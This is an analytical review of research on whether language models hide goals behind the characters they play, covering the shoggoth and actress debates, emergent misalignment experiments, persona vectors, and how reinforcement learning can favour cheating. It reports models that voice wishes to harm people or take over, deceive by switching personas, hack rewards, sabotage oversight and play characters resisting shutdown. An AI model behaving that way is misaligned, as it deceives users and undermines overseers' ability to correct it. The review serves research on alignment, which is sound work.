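Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT model's task is harder than being an actual human. One critic replied that the comparison makes no sense as it stands, because people's brains also make predictions, partly about what their senses will detect next. Perfectly predicting the signals from a person's retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting internet text, since each would require understanding almost everything that affects the signals or the text.

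Neither people nor models come close to perfection, so a fair comparison has to specify how well each must do. Even then, the critic found that neither task was clearly harder. People manage the human task better than GPT-4 does, but they would not predict text as well. The prediction games that Shlegeris and colleagues ran support this, because small models beat people at prediction but write much less coherently.

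Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the view that a system trained on human text could never become more capable than the writers. He agreed that the broader comparison of the two tasks would be false. His narrower claim is still correct, because a model's loss can keep falling after the model reaches human ability, and training can therefore continue to reward improvement.

That doesn't show that the improvements will make the model less like a person. An experienced detective predicts other people better than most of us do, perhaps by using ordinary human understanding unusually well.

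### From the task to the mind

Some critics accused Yudkowsky of treating a claim about the task as a claim about the mind. They argued that his title and final line describe what GPT models are, whereas most of his argument describes what training requires of them. Beckmann and colleagues' two taxi networks showed that a training objective does not determine how a network will meet it.

Yudkowsky has a better argument for his conclusion. He thinks choosing which human to imitate is much harder than imitating them, so he rejects the picture of a model as a machine that can become any human plus a simple component that chooses which one. Once a model has identified the speaker in enough detail, producing "mongo" is easy, but identifying the speaker in that much detail is extremely hard. In the mixture formula, most of the difficulty is in calculating p(z | context), the weights on the possible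 writers. None of those writers calculates the weights, so whatever does is the best candidate for an actress behind the characters.

But a system can infer who is writing without having goals. The calculation that distinguished the optimistic columnist from the pessimistic one had none, however accurate it was. To conclude that a predictor would have its own goals, Yudkowsky would need to show that inference about every kind of writer is easiest for a system that has them. A comment on *The meaning of Shoggoth AI memes* identifies a related assumption, that an inhuman reasoner is the simplest way to predict human text.

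That is a claim about what networks learn, and experiments can test it. One of Yudkowsky's critics suggested that models may mostly learn the same obvious concepts as brains, until developers scale them up far beyond what imitating people requires. If so, Yudkowsky could be right about an ideal predictor and wrong about most of the models people build.

### Simulators and role play

In "Simulators", janus compares a predictive model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how a storm develops, but they have no goals. Similarly, a model has learned how texts tend to develop, and characters, which the essay calls simulacra, appear when it continues a particular prompt. The comparison doesn't imply that the model reproduces a person's brain in detail.

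janus agrees with Yudkowsky about ability, writing that something able to predict everything is "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". They disagree about goals. In janus's picture, a character can have them, but the simulator has none.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related account in 2023, in which a chatbot plays a role. In their example, a game of twenty questions, the chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names something that fits its answers. If the player regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning first could choose an object there, but the choice would then be part of the text.

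This suggests a way to test whether a chatbot that appears to reveal a hidden goal really has one or is playing a role. Researchers can rewind the conversation and generate the revelation repeatedly. Someone who had really thought of a teapot would name it every time, so a different goal each time would suggest that the model was inventing a plausible secret for its character. Getting the same goal each time would be some evidence of a settled aim, although a strong stereotype about AI could produce the same result.

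Role play can be harmful. If a chatbot plays a character that wants to avoid being shut down, and it can send emails or move money, its actions have real consequences even if it doesn't actually have that desire.

### Where an assistant's goals might lie

Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's character could predict everything an AI assistant does. The answer depends on whether anything besides the Assistant pursues goals, and they describe several possibilities.

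The **operating system** view applies janus's picture to a finished assistant. The network runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the Assistant. Post-training may add simple features, such as a filter for sexual content, but these have no goals of their own.

In the **shoggoth** view, the network itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves those goals. In an extreme situation, it could stop playing the Assistant.

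The **router** view lies between these two. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems to be losing interest, until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its personas did. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude compared with the personas it selects. Its goal would be easy to guess from the post-training, and it might fail in unfamiliar situations.

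There may also be an **actor**, a second persona that plays the Assistant. Unlike a shoggoth, this persona would have a humanlike psychology, because the model learned it from text. An actor can play the Assistant faithfully, setting its own goals aside, or distort the part to serve them, as if an actor playing Hamlet made the prince call for higher pay for actors.

Finally, the network could be continuing a story like *Breaking Bad*, with the Assistant as a decent character who gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not have planned this, so studying its intentions at the beginning would reveal nothing wrong.

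These views imply different behaviour:

| View | What pursues goals | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | The Assistant's character accounts for all goal-directed behaviour |
| Shoggoth | The network itself | In some situations, the model stops acting like any persona and pursues an alien goal |
| Router | Personas, plus a simple rule for choosing between them | The choice of persona serves a goal that no persona has |
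| Unfaithful actor | Another humanlike persona | The Assistant's behaviour serves a recognisably human motive that is foreign to its character |
| Narrative | The characters, within a plot that steers them | The Assistant changes as a story would require, without having intended to |

While a faithful actor stays in character, it behaves exactly as the operating system view predicts, so the difference between the two may not matter much in practice.

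The shoggoth view is hard to test by watching a model's behaviour. When Simplicia, Doomimir's optimistic opponent in the dialogue, asks for a testable prediction, Doomimir compares the model to a con man who repays a $5 loan in the hope of borrowing more. Repaying the loan doesn't show that he can be trusted with a larger sum. The comparison is fair, but it means good behaviour can never be strong evidence against the shoggoth view. Evidence from inside networks may be more useful, although Marks and colleagues don't think the existing experiments, which mostly concern the effects of post-training, settle which view is right.

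### Deception without a deceiver

Marks and colleagues use two imaginary personas to show why the source of an assistant's behaviour matters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics.

The model could learn to say it doesn't know the results of the 2024 Olympics in two ways. It could turn Alice into a liar who knows the results and pretends not to, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone asks about the 2024 Olympics. Users are misled in either case, but when the model switches to Bob, no character lies, because Bob sincerely doesn't know the results and Alice is never asked.

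A company could achieve the same effect by sending every call about a faulty product to a new employee who has never heard of the fault. Each employee would be honest, and callers would blame the manager who arranged it. A model could do this without anyone arranging it, if training happened to reward a rule for switching personas. Someone who thinks deception requires an intention to deceive might therefore deny that this is deception, but users would still form a false belief about what the system can tell them.

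The two solutions call for different tests. A probe that detects when a character is lying might flag Alice, but it should not flag Bob. Asking about the 2024 Olympics and the 2022 football World Cup in the same question would be a better way to detect the switch. A lying Alice could describe the World Cup normally, whereas Bob would know nothing about either event.

### Reusing human concepts

One reply to the actress argument is that a network learns the most efficient way to do its task, and the most efficient way to predict people is probably to use the concepts they use. A model that has learned what a refund is, and why customers want one, can use that knowledge to predict the text of millions of complaints. Steele and colleagues found a small-scale example of this reuse in language models, which stored what a character believed and what was true in the same kind of representation.

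Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about post-training. A model that can already simulate people can use that ability to produce goal-directed behaviour flexibly, and most post-training is for tasks that a helpful, knowledgeable person could do. Adapting an existing persona should therefore be easier than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

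Training can also produce goal-directed behaviour without a model of humans. Programs that began as random networks have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement alone, without human games. Personas might therefore explain less of a model's behaviour if post-training grows much larger or involves tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Marks and colleagues had not noticed such a change during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially. They think personas could plausibly remain as good a guide to models' behaviour as they are now, or become a much poorer one.

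Even if models use human concepts, those concepts don't determine their goals. A con artist and an honest landlord both understand what a deposit is. MIRI's *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers whether such training makes an AI more likely to care about things like kindness, and answers "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It compares the problem to getting monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors would make success enormously more likely, but the task would still be hopeless.

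MIRI's comparison is persuasive only if training selects goals about as randomly as a monkey presses keys. Simplicia objects to this kind of counting argument. There are far more ways for a network to fit its training data and fail on new examples than to fit it and succeed, yet trained networks often succeed. The number of bad possibilities alone doesn't determine how likely they are, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Training may not favour the right goals, but the comparison gives no independent reason to think it won't.

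### What prediction requires a model to do

Simplicia also tests the drunkenness analogy on arithmetic. Researchers trained a small network on addition with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, where 8 plus 7 is 3. The network learned to place the numbers around a circle and use trigonometry to find their sum, which let it answer questions not in its training data. It had learned to predict the answers by doing the arithmetic. Simplicia asks why, if predicting arithmetic involves doing arithmetic, predicting kindness wouldn't involve being kind.

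Doomimir replies that arithmetic is only knowledge, whereas being drunk or nice takes something more. The distinction is reasonable, but kindness depends partly on knowledge. To predict what a kind person will do for a grieving friend, a model has to work out what would help, just as the kind person must. The kind person is also disposed to act on the answer, and a chatbot that gives the predicted reply acts on it too. Simplicia therefore argues that an actress's inner state doesn't matter as long as she stays in character.

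It is harder to establish whether she will stay in character. Simplicia mentions an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level in a video game. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still tended to run right, because reaching the coin and reaching the edge had been the same thing in training. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes corrected the problem. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure, which developers would need to do if the system were powerful enough to cause a disaster on its first mistake.

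They also disagree about what controls the model. Doomimir accepts that a model trained on human approval will represent a nice person, because this helps it predict which answers people will like. But he sees no reason why that representation should control the model, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants should control your brain. Simplicia answers that this assumes the model already contains an agent that uses the representation for its own purposes.

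Simplicia's reply is convincing for a base model, since prediction does not require a separate agent that consults a model of people. Doomimir's concern applies better to later training that rewards long-term planning, where mistakes by the people who rate a model's answers could matter a great deal. Simplicia points out that networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for each correct one, provided the correct label is still the most common. But raters who consistently prefer flattery to honesty violate that condition, because they reward the wrong answer most often.

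Using only human concepts would not guarantee good behaviour either, because a model may have learned its goals from an unpleasant person. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in persona-based assistants to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They see an advantage in this, because researchers can look for traits they already understand.

### How humanlike safe motivations need to be

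Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, responds to a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book by questioning the assumption that an AI with alien motivations must be dangerous. He is also unsure whether current methods will produce the strange drives that they predict, partly because a language model starts with human concepts that can shape its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, but the animals that evolution shaped had no concept of reproductive fitness to aim for.

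In his main argument, he grants that the drives may be strange. How dangerous that is depends largely on what people want the AI to do. If it were to run the world by its own values, small differences between those values and ours might have terrible results. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power has a more limited job, which it could do for unfamiliar reasons, provided it behaves safely whenever it has the opportunity to do serious harm.

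Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Image models can misclassify pictures after changes that would not fool a person, so they evidently don't see as people do. They can still be reliable enough for real use, including on images unlike those they learned from. But someone who searches for a misleading image can often find one, and a capable AI might search through possible plans similarly. An unusual plan could then expose a flaw in the AI's motivations that ordinary situations had not.

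Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that alien motivations could be safe enough. Yet he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motivations to turn down chances to gain power. Human concepts don't remove the difficulty, because an AI guided by "helpful" or "honest" will face decisions very unlike the ones people use those words for. As he writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, good behaviour on safe inputs must carry over to dangerous ones on "the first safety-critical try".

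## What post-training does with the characters learned from text

If a base model can already continue the words of a kind and honest person, developers may only need to make it use that person's voice reliably, rather than build kindness from nothing. John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in the essay *Alignment By Default*. Any model that predicts the world well enough, Wentworth reasoned, must contain a model of human values, because those values are part of the world. The main problem is then to find that part of the model and make it control what the system does. Wentworth gave ordinary training only about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of doing this unaided. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were more hopeful in 2023, arguing that an AI would learn human values early because those values are fairly simple and text is full of them.

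The mixture formula shows why post-training might need little data to select a character. Suppose a base model gives a helpful, honest character odds of one in a million, and each example reply in post-training is twice as probable from that character as from the alternatives. Twenty replies would raise the odds to about even, and ten more would raise them to about a thousand to one.

In this calculation, training examples change the relative odds of two characters only if the characters would reply differently. An honest shopkeeper and one who is honest only for fear of gossip give the same answers to ordinary questions, so their relative odds stay the same however many of those answers the training includes.

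### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues developed this idea into an empirical theory called the persona selection model, in which post-training mainly refines the language model's picture of the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in ways the example doesn't cover.

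A developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say either "I don't know" or "I can't say" when asked about them. Both answers would protect the secret, but "I don't know" is a lie, so the theory predicts that training the chatbot to say it would also make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, stating that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

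### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise from secure code or from insecure code presented as educational. Marks and colleagues report that it also did not arise when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code.

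One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that inferred its character from such code should behave like a poor programmer. Defenders replied that the flaws in this data look deliberate because they appear for no reason in the few lines the user asked for.

Both sides are partly right, as an invented example with three kinds of programmer shows. The second column gives each kind's share before training, and the third gives the chance that such a programmer adds a flaw without being asked to.

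| Programmer | Initial share | Chance of a flaw per task | Share after one flawed reply | Share after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and decent | 98% | 1% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 30% | 35% | 7% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 93% |

Carelessness explains a single flawed reply much better than malice does, but it explains five in a row much worse, because even careless programmers often get things right. If the user had requested the flaw, all three characters would have supplied it, so the probability of each would hardly change. The critic is still right that the theory would be more convincing if its supporters had announced this prediction beforehand.

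In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

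Researchers also found that thirty-five small training steps on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that thousands of insecure examples had caused, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. This supports the claim that selection takes little data, but it doesn't fit the Bayesian calculation very well. An ideal predictor that had seen thousands of flawed replies from one programmer would not revise its estimate of that programmer after so few good ones. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as nothing more than updating on evidence.

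### Features for villains

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This second network had learned 2.1 million "features" from pretraining text, and it broke GPT-4o's activations down into a small number of them at a time. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

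Of the ten most influential features, the strongest responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o reply like a comically evil villain, and weakening it suppressed bad behaviour in the misaligned versions. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the researchers' tests.

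*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this work on four open models. After training on subtly harmful advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. Only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising had such an effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

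Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably bring the misalignment back, as it should have if they were its source, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

One possible explanation, from the persona selection model, is that a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, while a harmful reply in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant. However, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model only on third-person stories about people can change the Assistant's traits when the characters resemble the Assistant. Resemblance may explain the difference, since a villain who wants to dominate others has little in common with a helpful assistant. The wording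 of model-written answers may also matter for reasons unrelated to character.

### Directions that survive post-training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a simpler way to find a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. This is much like the directions that Yu and colleagues computed for moral concerns. Chen's group found persona vectors for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues stress that the same vectors were involved whether the trait came from a prompt or from further training. Prompting selects among characters the model already has, so this suggests training partly does the same.

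*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the traits appeared, and it suppressed them most when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that probes could read emotions as accurately from base models as from post-trained ones.

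These results show that post-training keeps much of what the base model had learned about people. Post-training may still do more than select among the characters the model had already learned, because a network could use the same representations in a new way.

### The Assistant's place among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with 275 other roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. They had three open chatbots play each role and answer the same 240 questions. They then averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which these averages varied most. It ran from fantastical figures such as bards to professional ones such as consultants, and the ordinary Assistant was almost at the professional end. They define the Assistant axis as the average activation for the Assistant minus the average for the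 roles.

The researchers then took the Assistant axis from post-trained models and used it to steer base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led the base models to describe the speaker more often as a therapist or consultant, less often as someone with a religious purpose, and more often as kind or friendly. The axis already represented helpful people in base models, and post-training added the idea of being an AI.

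Lu and colleagues also report that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2. This is weaker evidence, because both versions processed the same replies, all written by the post-trained version. The wording of those replies could have produced the match, just as the wording of the invented conversations that Garg re-examined revealed the users' traits.

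Post-training selects the Assistant character, but the model can still be led out of it. When Lu and colleagues told the chatbots to adopt personas that would go along with harmful requests, they gave harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for the same kinds of question without the personas. One test of whether a model endorses a norm is whether it still follows the norm when playing a persona who rejects it. These models did badly on that test, although writing harmful advice in character is still quite different from acting on it.

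The models could also drift from the Assistant without any such instruction. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding, but moved away when a simulated user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Limiting how far the activations could move along the axis reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

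### Changing the stories about AI

The Assistant is an AI, so a model may also draw on what people have written about AIs. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and it continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

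Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this influence in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. In two versions, about 1 per cent of the text was invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

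| Writing about AI in the training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect, including in scenarios they did not cover. The case that ordinary writing about AI makes models dangerous is weaker than it looks, because the models at 45 and 51 per cent were close to the 50 per cent that random choice would give and may have had little tendency either way.

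Much of the benefit lasted through post-training. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which would be unexpected if models simply came to behave like the AIs described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model represents it clearly. The good documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

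*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that values taught during pretraining may not show until after post-training. At the end of pretraining, a model taught the values from the start scored 52.1 per cent on a test of them, and an ordinary model scored 49.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a character and post-training brings it out, but it also means that a base model's behaviour can be a poor guide to how it will behave after post-training.

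### When the model stops predicting

If post-training only taught a model which character was speaking, the model would still predict all other text as it did before, and models often do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as a line in a data file and completed the file.

Marks and colleagues also found a clear exception. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads means a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. Sonnet continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it gave substantially higher probabilities to the result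 that led to its preferred task. The base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

A model that gave heads a probability of 0.88 and tails 0.01 would predict a fair coin very badly, with an expected loss of 3.4 bits compared with 1 bit for even odds. The words were also the user's, so the Assistant's character should not have affected them. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The result would also fit the shoggoth view, in which the network has preferences of its own.

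Post-training also creates some new representations. In one comparison, under 1 per cent of features appeared only in the post-trained model. Many of these concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Even a few new features could matter a great deal, and researchers may recognise inherited features more easily than new ones.

Critics can fairly complain that the theory can explain almost any behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true, which people seldom do. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a model that portrays its character badly, like an actor given contradictory directions. They may be right, but if every unhumanlike action is explained this way, no action could be evidence against the theory.

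### Information that does not reach the answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that post-training also affects how models use what they represent. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions, asking each whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could separate the two kinds of text well, so the models did represent information that distinguishes them. Simple word counts could also separate them well, so the models may not have had any deep concept of AI writing.

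The models made little use of it in their own answers. Laubrock scored these answers with d′, which is zero for guessing and negative when a model tends to choose the wrong answer. Several scores were negative. On the same prompts, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. On summaries of textbook chapters, for example, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

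Post-training had the opposite effect on statements containing "not", such as that a city is not in a certain country. Probes of every base model classified these statements as true or false without error. Yet the base version of Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, tended to label true ones false and false ones true, with a d′ of −0.88. After training on example conversations, the model scored 4.54, the highest possible.

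To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations for the text being judged made little difference. But copying those for the words after it, including the cue to answer, transferred much or all of the change. Post-training had mainly altered how the models read out information they already had. There were exceptions in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, another open model, post-training had changed the representation of the "not" statements themselves, and copying it at one layer transferred 82 per cent of the improvement.

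Under the persona selection model, part of the decline could come from the Assistant's mistaken beliefs about how AIs write. Most of the post-trained models wrongly took long words and nouns as signs of an AI in the test's chat messages. But when Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons, so mistaken beliefs that examples can correct don't explain the whole decline.

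An assistant's wrong answer about a social norm is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the norm, and a right answer after post-training doesn't show that post-training taught it. Quite small amounts of data can also affect whether a model's judgements get better or worse. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news articles to a model's training, the model became better at judging newspaper and textbook texts, but its judgements of the chat messages were the reverse of the correct ones.

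### Heavier reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also bring out characters learned from text. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". The model's only feedback was a score, which contains far less information than a written reply, so the training probably selected a character the model had already learned.

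But a score also rewards whatever passes, whoever would have written it. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) sets out the mathematics for problems with checkable answers. Let π_ref(z | x) be the probability that the original model makes attempt z at problem x, and let V(z) be 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The best policy under the usual training objective is then:

π*(z | x) ∝ π_ref(z | x) × e^(V(z)/β)

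The number β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. As β gets smaller, the trained model comes to produce only passing attempts, in their original proportions to one another. A way of writing that more often leads to correct answers therefore becomes more common, even though nobody rewarded it directly. The paper found that after this training, a model's results on such problems varied less with the persona it was told to adopt, but it was less convincing as a kindergartener.

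The same formula shows when reinforcement would favour cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of its attempts at a programming task, and cheating always passes. If half of its honest attempts pass, cheating can rise to at most about 2 per cent of attempts. If only one in a hundred passes, cheating can rise to about 50 per cent. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard to do honestly, or that have faulty tests like those in Vaid's experiments.

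Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems may optimise what people can measure instead of what they want. A model trained on scores might likewise learn to get high scores without helping people. If cheating serves as evidence about the Assistant's character during training, it could also change the model's other behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

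Comparisons between stages of post-training have so far found no sharp change when reinforcement learning begins. In the models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage, most of the change came from training on example conversations, and later stages usually added little. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared four stages of the open model OLMo 3, from the base model to the version after reinforcement learning, on 1,652 situations in which people wanted advice. The variety of personas in the model's advice appeared to fall, but the size of the drop depended on which language model judged the replies. These models are small, and their reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than what leading companies now use.

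Marks and colleagues are unsure what happens at larger scales, and the studies they cite give mixed evidence on how much post-training can teach. In one, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement might also keep the Assistant but change it until it resembles nobody in the training text, for instance by gradually narrowing what it counts as dishonest.

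Researchers could test whether the inherited characters lose influence during long reinforcement learning by taking persona vectors from a large base model and using them to steer successive versions of it as training proceeds. If the characters are losing influence, the vectors should affect the model's behavior less and less. Repeating the coin-flip test on the same versions would show whether the model's preferences were spreading further into text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing.
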